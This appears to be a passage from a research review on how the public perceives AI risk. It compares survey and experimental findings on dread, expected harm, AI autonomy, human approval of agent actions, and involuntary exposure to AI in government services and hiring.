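Two pairs of scenarios suggest that who is in charge affects how people rate AI. AI that is always subordinate to people at work scored 6.6, while AI in leadership positions scored −30.1. AI that carries out medical diagnoses scored 16.0, while AI that decides on treatments scored −15.1. Participants also rated the more powerful AI as much riskier in both pairs, at 40.8 against 13.4 at work and 45.9 against 20.9 in medicine. They may therefore have objected to the harm they expected rather than to AI being in charge.

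When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should focus on, 45.3 per cent chose human control and supervision, while transparency came second with 13.0 per cent. People can want human control as protection against surveillance, unfair dismissal or any other harm on the list, so its popularity does not show that they value it for its own sake. This may explain why control was so popular even though losing it was only the eighth-worst scenario.

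The survey also measured general self-efficacy, people's belief that they can perform tasks and handle challenges. It had no significant association with perceived risk, although people low in self-efficacy should have seen more risk in the scenarios if a general feeling of powerlessness made AI seem dangerous. People who scored higher on a scale of readiness for AI saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.175). That scale is closer to a measure of perceived control over AI, but it covers understanding of AI as well as confidence in using it. Age, gender, technology readiness and AI readiness together explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in perceived risk.

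### Does likelihood explain the ratings?

Perceived likelihood does not explain which scenarios people disliked. Across the 71 scenarios, it did not correlate significantly with risk (0.15) or value (0.05). People thought it unlikely that AI would decide about our death, but gave that scenario the second-lowest value. They thought loss of control was only slightly more likely than the average scenario, though they answered before the Hugging Face breach and might now give a different estimate.

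The question about value, as worded in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), told participants to assume that the development comes true. They therefore had little reason to consider a scenario's likelihood, so their answers do not show that people ignore probability.

Expected harm also depends on how likely the scenario is to cause harm if it comes true, which the survey did not ask about. Two people could give the same high likelihood to humans losing control of AI within ten years, but one might expect a few days of disruption while the other expects mass death.

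The risk ratings don't fill this gap, because it is unclear what participants meant by them. Participants gave AI destroying humanity a lower risk rating (42.3) than AI independently writing news (50.3). This makes no sense if they were judging only how bad each development would be if it happened. It makes more sense if they also considered likelihood, since they thought AI would probably write news (likelihood rating 55.5) and probably not destroy humanity (−19.8). But if everyone had considered likelihood, the risk and likelihood ratings should have been more closely related across the scenarios. Participants may have understood the question in different ways.

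### Experts and the public

Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI researchers to rate the same 71 scenarios. On average, the researchers saw less risk than the public (19.3 against 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2), though they were still slightly negative overall (−4.0).

Risk also counted for less in the researchers' overall judgements of AI than in the public's. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and ran a separate regression for each group. The coefficient for risk was −0.361 among the public and −0.195 among the researchers, while the coefficients for benefit were closer, at 0.703 and 0.623.

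One explanation is that the public's risk ratings include dread as well as expected harm, and the researchers' ratings include less dread. Another is that members of the public have a general liking or dislike of AI that affects all their answers. The correlation between risk and benefit, −0.64 among the public and only −0.30 among the researchers, supports the second explanation. The researchers might also play down the risks of a technology their careers depend on. They were a convenience sample, mostly from Germany, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

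### Differences between countries and uses

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China through personal networks and compared their views of AI. The German participants rated loss of control at 70.4 for risk and −66.7 for value, while the Chinese participants rated it at 6.7 and −3.7. The Chinese participants also thought it much less likely (−37.0, against 0.0 for the Germans).

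But these figures are very unreliable because only about a dozen people in each country rated each scenario. For example, the same German sample gave its highest risk rating, 83.3, to AI increasing social justice, while respondents in the survey of 1,100 Germans rated that risk at only 28.3.

Averages across all the scenarios are more trustworthy. The German participants saw more risk than the Chinese (18.4 against 3.5), saw less benefit (7.1 against 21.5), and rated the scenarios lower in value (−11.9 against 19.7). Rated risk and benefit did not fully explain the gap in value. For a scenario rated neutral on both, the regressions predict a value about 10 points below neutral in Germany and about 10 points above it in China.

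Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government might explain some of the more positive Chinese ratings. Trust could matter because people who trust their government may believe it can control AI on their behalf. But the survey did not measure trust in government or perceived controllability, so this is a guess.

In a much larger study, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matched to the country's population by age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53.

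Random differences between individuals could not explain this spread. Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole survey. Depending on the occupation, the variance in average fear ranged from 1.0 to 4.2 across the artificial countries and from 13.2 to 37.1 across the real ones.

The countries agreed more about which uses were frightening. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. The German ratings fit this pattern. AI that administers justice scored 64.6 for risk, and AI that writes news scored 50.3.

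Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in jobs that require human qualities it seems to lack. Participants rated how far each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. For each additional trait on which participants thought AI could meet the job's requirement, fear was about one point lower. The number of matching traits explained 40 per cent of the variation in country averages but only 0.4 per cent of the variation in individual answers.

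It also substantially underestimated the fear of AI judges. Lack of choice might be the missing factor, because a defendant can't ignore the verdict or pick another judge the way a reader can pick another news site. But a wrong verdict can also do far more damage than a bad article, and Dong and colleagues didn't ask about choice or expected harm. They cite a study by Ge and colleagues, which found that Chinese people placed less importance on controlling AI, and more on connecting with it, than European Americans did. If the wish for control varies between cultures, the effect of losing it could vary too.

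Studies disagree on which uses of AI seem risky. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, measured the social risk and social value that people attribute to AI. Brauner and colleagues report that participants attributed less social value to AI when they saw more risk in it, as in the German survey, but saw medical applications as particularly risky. Respondents in the German survey rated AI diagnosis the most useful of 71 scenarios and considerably less risky than average.

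### AI on the classical scales

The most direct way to compare AI with nuclear power or surgery is to have people rate it on the same nine scales, including controllability and voluntariness. The Basel Risk Norms, a data set that Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, contain such ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. In online surveys, 2,360 people each rated 20 risks on the nine scales, and another 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 risks were. Each risk therefore received about 47 ratings on every scale and 150 ratings of its overall riskiness.

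Hussain and colleagues do not report AI's scores in the text of their article, including those for dread and control. Their surveys ended on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, so the scores would reflect how people saw AI before most of them had used a chatbot. A brief search of the web and research databases found no other study that rates AI on the full set of classical scales.

Other researchers have borrowed the method but chosen different scales. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* examines how much people want AI involved in various tasks, using ratings of how subjective each task is and how risky errors would be. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) covers 100 applications and a sample of 587 people representative of the US population. Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability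 explained over 90 per cent of the variation in how acceptable the applications seemed. Controllability and voluntariness are not among these five qualities. Reduced accountability is the closest to controllability, since a system is hard to correct if nobody has to answer for it, but people can be accountable for a system they cannot stop.

Hussain and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to the Basel data, which used the classical scales with a much longer list of hazards. They found that one dimension dominated. It included dread and deadliness, and it correlated at 0.82 with overall riskiness. Newness and lack of knowledge, which should have formed a separate dimension, were often related to it as well.

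Together, the nine scales predicted 82 per cent of the variation in average riskiness for hazards that Hussain and colleagues had held back from the model. Adding information about the words that people associate with each hazard raised this to 91 per cent, partly by capturing emotional reactions that the nine scales had missed. Riskiness ratings therefore seem to reflect a good deal of feeling, including some that the dread scale does not capture.

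### What a risk rating contains

The overlap between scales makes it hard to tell what causes what. According to *Effect of social media use on food safety risk perception*, researchers in this tradition think dread, knowledge and controllability precede and influence perceived risk. Correlations cannot establish that order, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that it can be reversed. Distrust of technology companies could also make AI seem both more dangerous and less controllable, without either belief causing the other.

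If a rating of "risk" already contains dread, a regression can miss a real effect of control. Suppose that H is the harm a person expects, L is how uncontrollable AI seems to them, and lack of control adds to their concern directly:

concern = H + gL

If they answer the question about risk by reporting their whole concern, and not just the harm they expect, then

rated risk = H + gL

A regression of concern on rated risk and L would then give a coefficient of 1 for rated risk and 0 for L. Control would seem not to matter once risk was held fixed, even if g were large. This objection applies to the German result for loss of control. Its value was close to the prediction, but people may have rated loss of control as risky partly because they dreaded having no control.

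It would help if researchers asked participants how many people out of 1,000 an AI system would injure in a year and how seriously, and then asked separately how concerned the participants were. In the early studies of nuclear power, researchers similarly asked people to estimate deaths. This would work for self-driving cars or medical AI, but it is less clear what participants should count in scenarios where AI knows their secrets or makes political decisions.

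Even with better measures of harm, the scenarios would differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of control. An AI manager differs from an AI assistant in its power, its tasks, the mistakes it can make and the people who benefit from it. Researchers have to describe the same system doing the same job and change only how independently it acts.

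## Experiments that vary how autonomous an AI is

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, came close to doing this in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. They invented an AI assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and looks up and summarises information. Depending on the experiment, they varied whether Corion was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), or both. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

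### What participants read and answered

One group read seven statements describing Corion as autonomous, including that it can turn itself on at any time and "acts completely independently from others in the world". They then read an example in which a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room and Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat, and kept reading about the world for a long time. The comparison group read that Corion can never turn itself on and that, after the same breeze, it stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. In the texts about sentience, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing.

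Participants then rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Perceived harm was the average of three ratings, including one for "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". A second measure, AI caution, averaged support for three bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. Both measures concern AI in general, so reading about Corion could affect them only if participants generalised from one fictional assistant to AI as a whole.

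Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the texts to create all four versions of Corion. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they had suggested ideas that the descriptions were meant to keep apart. The table gives the effect of autonomy in the three experiments that varied it. The Cohen's d values for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published statistics.

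| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | Not significant (d = 0.12) |
| 3 | 741 | Partial eta squared = 0.01 (d ≈ 0.24) | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | Partial eta squared = 0.003 (d ≈ 0.11) | Not significant (d ≈ 0) |

### How small the effect is

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that one factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors in the experiment:

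partial eta squared = effect variation / (effect variation + unexplained variation)

Corion's autonomy accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in perceived harm in Experiment 3 and about 0.3 per cent in Experiment 4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen person who read about the other Corion about 57 times out of 100 in Experiment 3 and 53 times in Experiment 4, compared with 50 if autonomy had no effect.

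Weighted by sample size, the three estimates average about 0.16, with a margin of error from roughly 0.09 to 0.24. The effect is probably real but below the conventional threshold for a small one. Participants had certainly taken in the text, since in Experiment 1 they rated the autonomous Corion at 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other at 12, a difference of 3.2 standard deviations.

Pauketat and colleagues also report an average effect of autonomy of about 0.7, which would be fairly large, but this figure pools seven outcomes, most of which have little to do with fear. One is perceived autonomy, which only checks that the description worked. Two measure how much sentience and mind people attribute to Corion, and two measure how far people think AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, which is if anything the opposite of fearing them. In Experiment 1, the seven effects average 1.02, but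 the effects on perceived harm and support for bans average only 0.20. The pooled figure is useful for comparing autonomy with sentience, which had a larger average effect of 0.9, but quoting it as the effect of autonomy on fear would exaggerate that effect more than fourfold.

### More fear, or more expected harm?

The experiments did not hold expected harm constant, and perceived harm was one of their measures. People thought AI was slightly more harmful after reading about an autonomous one. We would expect this under the rival interpretation, because an assistant that sets its own goals could reasonably seem more likely to do damage.

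To show that autonomy does more than raise perceived harm, an experiment would need an outcome that rises by more than the increase in perceived harm can explain. Support for bans is the nearest candidate, and it did not rise, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Perceived harm and support for bans correlated at about 0.5, so an effect of 0.16 on perceived harm would be expected to produce an effect of only about 0.08 on support for bans, which even Experiment 4 could easily have missed. A direct effect on support for bans much larger than 0.1 looks unlikely. However, the bans covered things like AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, and someone alarmed by an assistant that ignores its instructions might not object to either.

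In Experiment 1, people who read that Corion was autonomous also thought it was considerably more sentient (d = 1.30). This is the problem Dafoe and colleagues identified, that readers fill in details the text leaves out. Experiments 3 and 4 reduced this problem by telling everyone whether Corion could feel, and autonomy still raised perceived harm. Sentience had raised perceived harm in Experiment 2 (d = 0.32), where the text didn't specify Corion's autonomy and people inferred that a machine with feelings was also independent. Once the text specified both, sentience no longer had any effect on perceived harm. People therefore seem to find an AI's independence more threatening than its feelings, though neither worries them much.

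### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, had found broader effects nine years earlier. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, which psychologists call realistic threats, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

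Both experiments found that autonomy makes machines seem more threatening, but only the earlier one found that it makes people want to hold the technology back. This may be because a robot able to disobey has escaped control in a way that Corion, an assistant reading about the wind, has not. The questions also differed. Opposing robotics research is a natural response to alarming robots, whereas a ban on AI-enhanced humans has little to do with Corion. Physical robots shown on video may also be more frightening than an assistant.

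Złotowski and colleagues also examined what linked autonomy to the opposition. Realistic threats and identity threats each statistically explained part of the link, and realistic threats often explained more. Realistic threats are close to expected harm, so much of this result fits the rival reading. The part explained by identity threats doesn't, but it isn't clearly about control either, because a person can resent a machine for being too much like a human even if it is safe and obedient. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, likewise connected aversion to autonomous technology with concerns about both human uniqueness and control over the situation.

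### Automation against stakes

If people respond to expected harm, autonomy should worry them more when a mistake would be serious. In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 323 people from Gulf Arab states and 316 from the UK in late 2023. Their scenarios involved either a cleaning robot (low stakes) or a smart car (high stakes), each with low or high automation. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that they were concerned about the potential risks, and from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about the ethical implications.

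| Scenario | Risk concern, UK | Risk concern, Gulf | Ethical concern, UK | Ethical concern, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, low automation | 2.60 | 3.42 | 2.90 | 4.83 |
| Cleaning robot, high automation | 2.63 | 3.35 | 3.05 | 4.48 |
| Smart car, low automation | 4.44 | 4.06 | 5.18 | 5.54 |
| Smart car, high automation | 5.16 | 4.26 | 6.49 | 5.76 |

Risk concern depended far more on the stakes than on the level of automation. Averaged over the two levels of automation, it was 2.2 points higher for the car than for the robot in the UK and 0.8 points higher in the Gulf. Averaged over the two products, it was 0.4 points higher with high automation than with low automation in the UK and less than 0.1 points higher in the Gulf.

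These averages hide an informative pattern in the British answers. More automation made almost no difference to concern about the cleaning robot, but it raised concern about the car by 0.72 points, a medium-sized effect (d ≈ 0.6). Expected harm would produce this pattern. If automation raises the probability of a failure by Δp, and a failure does harm h, then

increase in expected harm = Δp × h

which is tiny when h is a badly cleaned floor and large when it is a car crash. Someone who disliked handing over control as such should have minded the self-directed cleaning robot too. It remains possible that people mind losing control only when something important depends on it, and the survey can't distinguish that from expected harm. The contrast may also have been weaker for the robot. When Rahman and colleagues tried out the scenarios, some people did not immediately notice a difference between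 the two cleaning robots, so they added a picture of a remote control to the less automated one.

The survey did not hold expected harm constant, but its regressions allow a rough check on whether automation adds to ethical concern beyond the effect of expected harm. British participants rated the highly automated car 0.72 points higher for risk than the less automated one, and 0.48 points lower for the positive changes it could bring. Based on the regression coefficients, those differences should raise ethical concern by about 1.0 point, but it rose by 1.31. The remaining 0.3 could reflect an objection to automation itself. It could also be an artefact, because a single question measures perceived risk imprecisely and so may not capture its full effect. Because that question asked about concern, the risk ratings may also already include some dislike of losing control.

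The large effect attributed to stakes is also not due to stakes alone, because cars and cleaning robots differ in many other ways, including how much people have read about accidents involving them.

### Asking before acting

Some recent experiments use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, instead of descriptions of AI, and vary what the agent may do without asking. Most people seem to want to keep some control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 everyday and work scenarios, found that respondents preferred to let AI do much of a task while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision.

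Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, found that people did not necessarily worry less when an agent asked for approval more often. They had 450 Americans supply real personal information, including things they did not want certain people to know. An agent then joined an online group chat on each participant's behalf, with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version of the agent needed approval for every message. Another asked only when a separate detector flagged something sensitive. A third sent everything itself, and the participant could watch but not intervene.

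People whose agent never asked for approval were not significantly more concerned about privacy, or significantly less trusting of the agent, than people who approved every message. The version that asked only about sensitive messages did best. Among people whose agent had access to all their information, it lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49, compared with constant approval. It also made people feel more in control, even though they had fewer chances to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and burden them with responsibility.

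Expected harm differed between the groups, because people who approved every message could delete a secret before it went out, while those who could only watch could not. If people's worry had simply tracked the danger, those who approved every message should have been less worried than those who could only watch. The difficulty of checking may explain why they did not feel much safer. When asked whether the agent had revealed anything sensitive, 62 per cent of those who approved every message answered correctly, compared with 58 per cent of those who could only watch and 68 per cent of those consulted selectively.

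The same experiment offers some evidence that control matters beyond harm. Each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.48 points less privacy concern, in a statistical model that also included whether people believed the agent had disclosed something sensitive. But expected harm also depends on how damaging people thought a leak would be and how likely they thought another was. The model included neither, so the association with perceived control could reflect either one. The experiment also did not directly assign people a level of perceived control, so worry may have made them feel less in control.

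### When actions can be undone

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment with much lower stakes. Seventy-two people did three tasks in a mock online shop with an AI assistant, and nobody paid for anything. In one mode, the assistant only recommended products and options. In the other, it put items in the basket, applied coupons and chose the shipping, but the user could undo or edit everything. When the assistant acted without explaining itself, people finished about 26 seconds faster, but their unease still rose by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Their trust fell by 0.35 points and their perceived control by 0.61.

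This experiment is better evidence of a dislike of losing control than the Corion experiments, because a wrong item in an imaginary basket does almost no harm. But participants may have answered as if they were spending real money, and the experiment did not measure how likely or costly they thought a mistake would be.

Another result makes it doubtful that lack of control caused the unease. Half the participants used a version of the assistant that previewed its actions and briefly gave reasons for them. With the preview, letting the assistant act no longer reduced trust or perceived control. If people had been more uneasy when the assistant acted because they lost control, the preview should have removed that difference too. But it lowered unease by a similar amount whether the assistant acted or only recommended, so people were still more uneasy when it acted. The experiment had only 72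 participants, though, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two reductions.

People may react more strongly when an AI's actions are irreversible. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, manage files and send messages. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. On five-point scales, the students rated their trust at 3.10 for this task and their wish to approve actions beforehand at 4.65. For a task with higher stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit, they rated their trust at 3.80 and their wish to approve actions at 2.40. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

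Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment and email tasks differ in several ways and that their design cannot isolate the cause, so the results do not show that reversibility matters more than stakes. In the assignment task, the agent only identified the right file, so the students could check its answer before acting on it. In the email task, it took an action that another person would see. The students also rated the email task as less successful (3.70 against 4.80), so they may have wanted to approve emails partly because they expected worse ones. The student who wanted a guardrail said they might have wanted to add or remove some context. This is a concern about the result, which a preview would let people improve.

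### Equal ability, different control

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's ability constant by using the same model throughout, and varied who made the decisions. In groups of three, 243 people played bargaining games, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They had a different form of AI help in each game. An Advisor proposed trades that the player could accept or reject, a Coach commented on the player's own proposals, and a Delegate traded on the player's behalf. Afterwards, 44 per cent preferred the Advisor and only 19 per cent the Delegate, although only access to the Delegate significantly increased the group's total gains.

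This is close to an equal-harm comparison, since the group did at least as well under the form with the least human control. But much of the benefit went to other players, and the evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive. Players may also not have realised that the Delegate was doing better. The experiment shows that people like to keep the final decision, but preferring an Advisor in a chip game is very different from dreading a Delegate.

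Experiments that vary an AI's autonomy need to keep its perceived reliability constant, as well as its ability. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, varied the level and reliability of automation across three experiments. More automation reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing what happens, and people who felt less agency took fewer risks. Greater reliability increased both their sense of agency and their risk-taking. The feeling of control therefore depends partly on how well a system works, which makes its effects harder to separate from those of expected harm. Chen and Zhang measured risk-taking, so their results do not show whether automation makes people afraid.

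The experiments on AI agents cover only users' control over a system that works for them. A person who lets an assistant send emails can usually decide not to use it, but people who feel they have lost control over a government that uses AI don't have that choice.

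## AI in public services that citizens cannot avoid

Tax offices, benefit agencies and courts are among the clearest cases of involuntary exposure to AI. A taxpayer who dislikes the software her tax office uses can't file her return with a different one. If having no choice makes AI more worrying, the effect should appear in services like these.

In a preregistered experiment from 2025, researchers described such services to 1,198 people in an online sample that resembled the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions, one each of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each service, the researchers randomly assigned participants one of five versions.

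In the first version, human officials did most of the work, often slowly or inconsistently. In the second, an AI system checked tax returns, processed welfare claims or scored defendants' risk, and the text mentioned only benefits, such as faster refunds and more consistent decisions. The other three versions repeated this text, and each added a paragraph about a different drawback. In one, officials had lost so much expertise that they could barely check the AI (dependency). In another, people had little hope of overturning its decisions (no effective appeal). In the last, nobody could find out how the AI reached its decisions (opacity).

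After each description, participants rated their agreement with two statements about trust in the government and two about control, on scales from 1 to 7. One control statement was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The other was about anonymous forces making decisions that affect the participant's life. The table shows the average ratings. The trust figures in the last three rows are calculated from the published differences.

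| Description | Felt loss of control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI, benefits only | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 5.43 | 2.70 |
| AI, benefits and no effective appeal | 5.36 | 2.76 |
| AI, benefits and opacity | 5.43 | 2.66 |

### More trust, less control

The beneficial AI raised trust by half a point, but it also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither result looks like chance, since both margins of error (0.40 to 0.62 for trust and 0.24 to 0.48 for loss of control) are above zero.

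This is strong evidence that people can see a benefit in AI and still feel less in control. If their answers about control had only reflected how much they liked what they read, the description that raised trust should also have made them feel more in control. The three drawbacks did fit that pattern, lowering trust and increasing the feeling of lost control. Participants were assigned descriptions at random, so differences between trusting and distrustful people can't explain the result.

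Participants read descriptions of human officials in which bias and fatigue made judges' bail decisions unpredictable and delays in welfare payments caused hardship. They still felt more in control with these officials than with an AI described as faster and more consistent.

The researchers predicted the rise in trust but made no prediction about control. The feeling of lost control rose most for bail (0.43) and least for welfare (0.23), where the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Welfare had the largest gain in trust, at 0.67 points compared with about 0.4 for the other two services. Perhaps a large enough benefit makes up for some of the lost control, but three services are too few to tell.

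These results don't rule out the rival interpretation, because the experiment did not measure how much harm people expected. A pilot study with 301 other people gives some idea of what the participants may have been thinking. It used the same descriptions and measured whether respondents thought the government could still function without AI, whether its decisions were hard to scrutinise, and whether people could effectively challenge unfair treatment. The table shows how much each AI description changed the answers, compared with the description of human officials.

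| Description | Government can't function without AI | Decisions hard to scrutinise | Can challenge unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | +0.81 | +0.36 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Benefits and dependency | +1.57 | +0.83 | −0.69 |
| Benefits and no effective appeal | +1.31 | +0.92 | −0.90 |
| Benefits and opacity | +0.84 | +1.00 | −0.80 |

The first row shows that people inferred some dependency and secrecy from the text about benefits, which mentioned neither. They may have felt less in control because they reasonably guessed that a government using AI would be harder to check and less able to change course. That guess could also have led them to expect more harm.

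The order of the descriptions may have exaggerated the effect. Three of the five versions contained a warning about AI and everyone read three descriptions, so about half the ratings of the purely beneficial AI probably came from people who had already read at least one warning. Some unease from those warnings could have carried over into their ratings. Comparing only the first description each person read would avoid this problem.

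The phrase "anonymous forces" describes a machine better than it describes a judge, so people could also have agreed with that statement more readily without feeling much worse. The experiment had no version in which human officials were as fast and consistent as the AI, so it's unclear whether people trusted the government more because it used AI or because it had become efficient.

### What the warnings changed

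Adding any of the three drawbacks to the description of benefits raised participants' feeling of lost control by roughly another 0.9 points and cut their trust by about a point. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

Demand for AI is harder to interpret in the other two versions. After reading about human officials, 45.4 per cent wanted more AI, compared with 23 per cent after reading about the beneficial system. The second figure may be lower because that group had read about a state that already used AI for the job, not because they disapproved of it. The researchers also report that 45.4 per cent of people felt a lack of control after reading about human officials. The repeated figure could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the averages are a more reliable measure of felt control.

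The warnings gave people many reasons to expect harm. In the tax warning about dependency, the AI had recently made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody had the expertise to find the cause. In the warning about opacity, critics said the AI might favour the wealthy. The warning about appeals described the result as a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Someone who cared only about expected harm would probably want less AI after reading any of these.

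The experiment also did not include matching warnings about human officials. It described them as slow and fallible, but never as refusing to give reasons or making decisions that were practically impossible to overturn. A welfare office run that way might make people feel just as powerless. The large effects of the warnings may therefore reflect dislike of unaccountable government more than dislike of AI.

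The three drawbacks also seemed hard to separate in the pilot. People who read that the AI was opaque became almost as doubtful about challenging a decision as people who read that appeals were ineffective. This is another example of the problem Dafoe and colleagues described, and it means the experiment can't show which drawback did most to make people feel they had lost control.

In every version of the experiment, nobody could refuse to have the service handle their case. The experiment therefore tests how people's sense of control changes within an unavoidable service, but provides little evidence on whether being unable to avoid the service makes people more concerned. The control statements are also about the country's government, so they mainly measure democratic control, not personal control.

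### The people most exposed

Most people surveyed about AI in the welfare system do not depend on welfare. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK that compared benefit recipients with other citizens. The researchers asked whether people would accept faster decisions from an AI if it wrongly rejected more claims. Many citizens would accept a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but recipients were considerably more reluctant.

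This fits the idea that people mind AI more when they cannot avoid it, since someone who relies on a benefit can hardly refuse the system that awards it. But a wrongful rejection also costs a recipient much more than it costs a person imagining one. Someone who cares only about outcomes should accept the faster AI if

value of the time saved > extra probability of wrongful rejection × cost of a wrongful rejection

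Recipients would probably value both sides more highly, because waiting for money is hard on them too. Their reluctance could come from a fear of losing essential income rather than an objection to having no choice.

The purpose of a decision also affects how people react. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments in a national US survey, which found that people more readily accept algorithms in decisions designed to assist people. One possible reason is that people usually apply for assistance, whereas policing and sentencing are imposed on them. But a mistaken sentence also often does more harm to a person than a mistaken decision about assistance, so the effects of purpose, choice and expected harm are again hard to separate.

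*Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy* (Livingston, 2024) introduces an index of people's aversion to government use of AI and examines two possible causes: how risky people think a policy area is, and how far they think it calls for subjective judgement. Both contributed, but perceived risk had the larger effect. Livingston follows Slovic in treating felt loss of control as part of risk perception, so the risk ratings may already include it. The result therefore does not show that risk matters more than loss of control.

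A field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested whether people's views of AI in government change after they have an algorithm imposed on them. They hired more than 1,500 American online workers and gave some a human manager and others an algorithmic one. The manager gave each worker either a task that paid $3 or a less attractive one that paid $1. The workers could not choose their manager, and some did not get the task they wanted.

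According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), an algorithmic manager affected workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their views on AI in policing, welfare or education, even when their experience with it was bad. Expert comments about AI, which some workers read as part of their tasks, did change their views. Days later, those who had read about benefits such as accuracy were more supportive of its use in government, while those who had read about risks such as racial bias were less supportive.

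Opinions about AI in government therefore seem to depend more on beliefs about its benefits and harms than on having recently taken orders from an algorithm. This favours the rival reading only modestly, because an eight-minute task is a mild imposition and a worker who disliked the manager could leave. People might connect their own powerlessness with government policy only after an experience such as losing a benefit.

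### Chosen and assigned AI

Researchers have tested involuntary exposure to AI much less than loss of control. The ideal experiment would offer everyone the same public service and let only a randomly selected half refuse the AI. But the most direct comparison of AI that people chose with AI that was assigned to them comes from hiring.

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of the call and explained that a human recruiter would make the decision.

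Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose to be interviewed by the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a major reason, because the AI was available whenever applicants liked, including immediately.

Having a choice made little difference to whether people accepted a job offer. The acceptance rate was 92.57 per cent among those who had chosen the AI and 92.14 per cent among those assigned to it. With this number of offers, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so a large effect is unlikely.

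This comparison is not fully random, because people who choose an AI differ from people who are assigned one. The assigned group included applicants who would have preferred a human, which should have lowered its acceptance rate if they resented the AI. A fairer comparison uses everyone who had a choice, whichever interviewer they picked. This group accepted about 92.6 per cent of offers, so the difference is still under half a percentage point.

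However, data on job acceptance leave out the people who objected most. About 5 per cent of the assigned AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and these applicants were unlikely to get an offer. Fewer than one in ten applicants received an offer, and those who did had good reason to accept it whatever they thought of the interview. The experiment suggests that imposing an AI interviewer puts off a small minority and hardly affects the later decisions of the rest.

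The result may not extend to public services. The job applicants could look for work elsewhere, and the AI only asked them questions. A welfare claimant cannot apply elsewhere, and might react quite differently if an AI also decided the claim.

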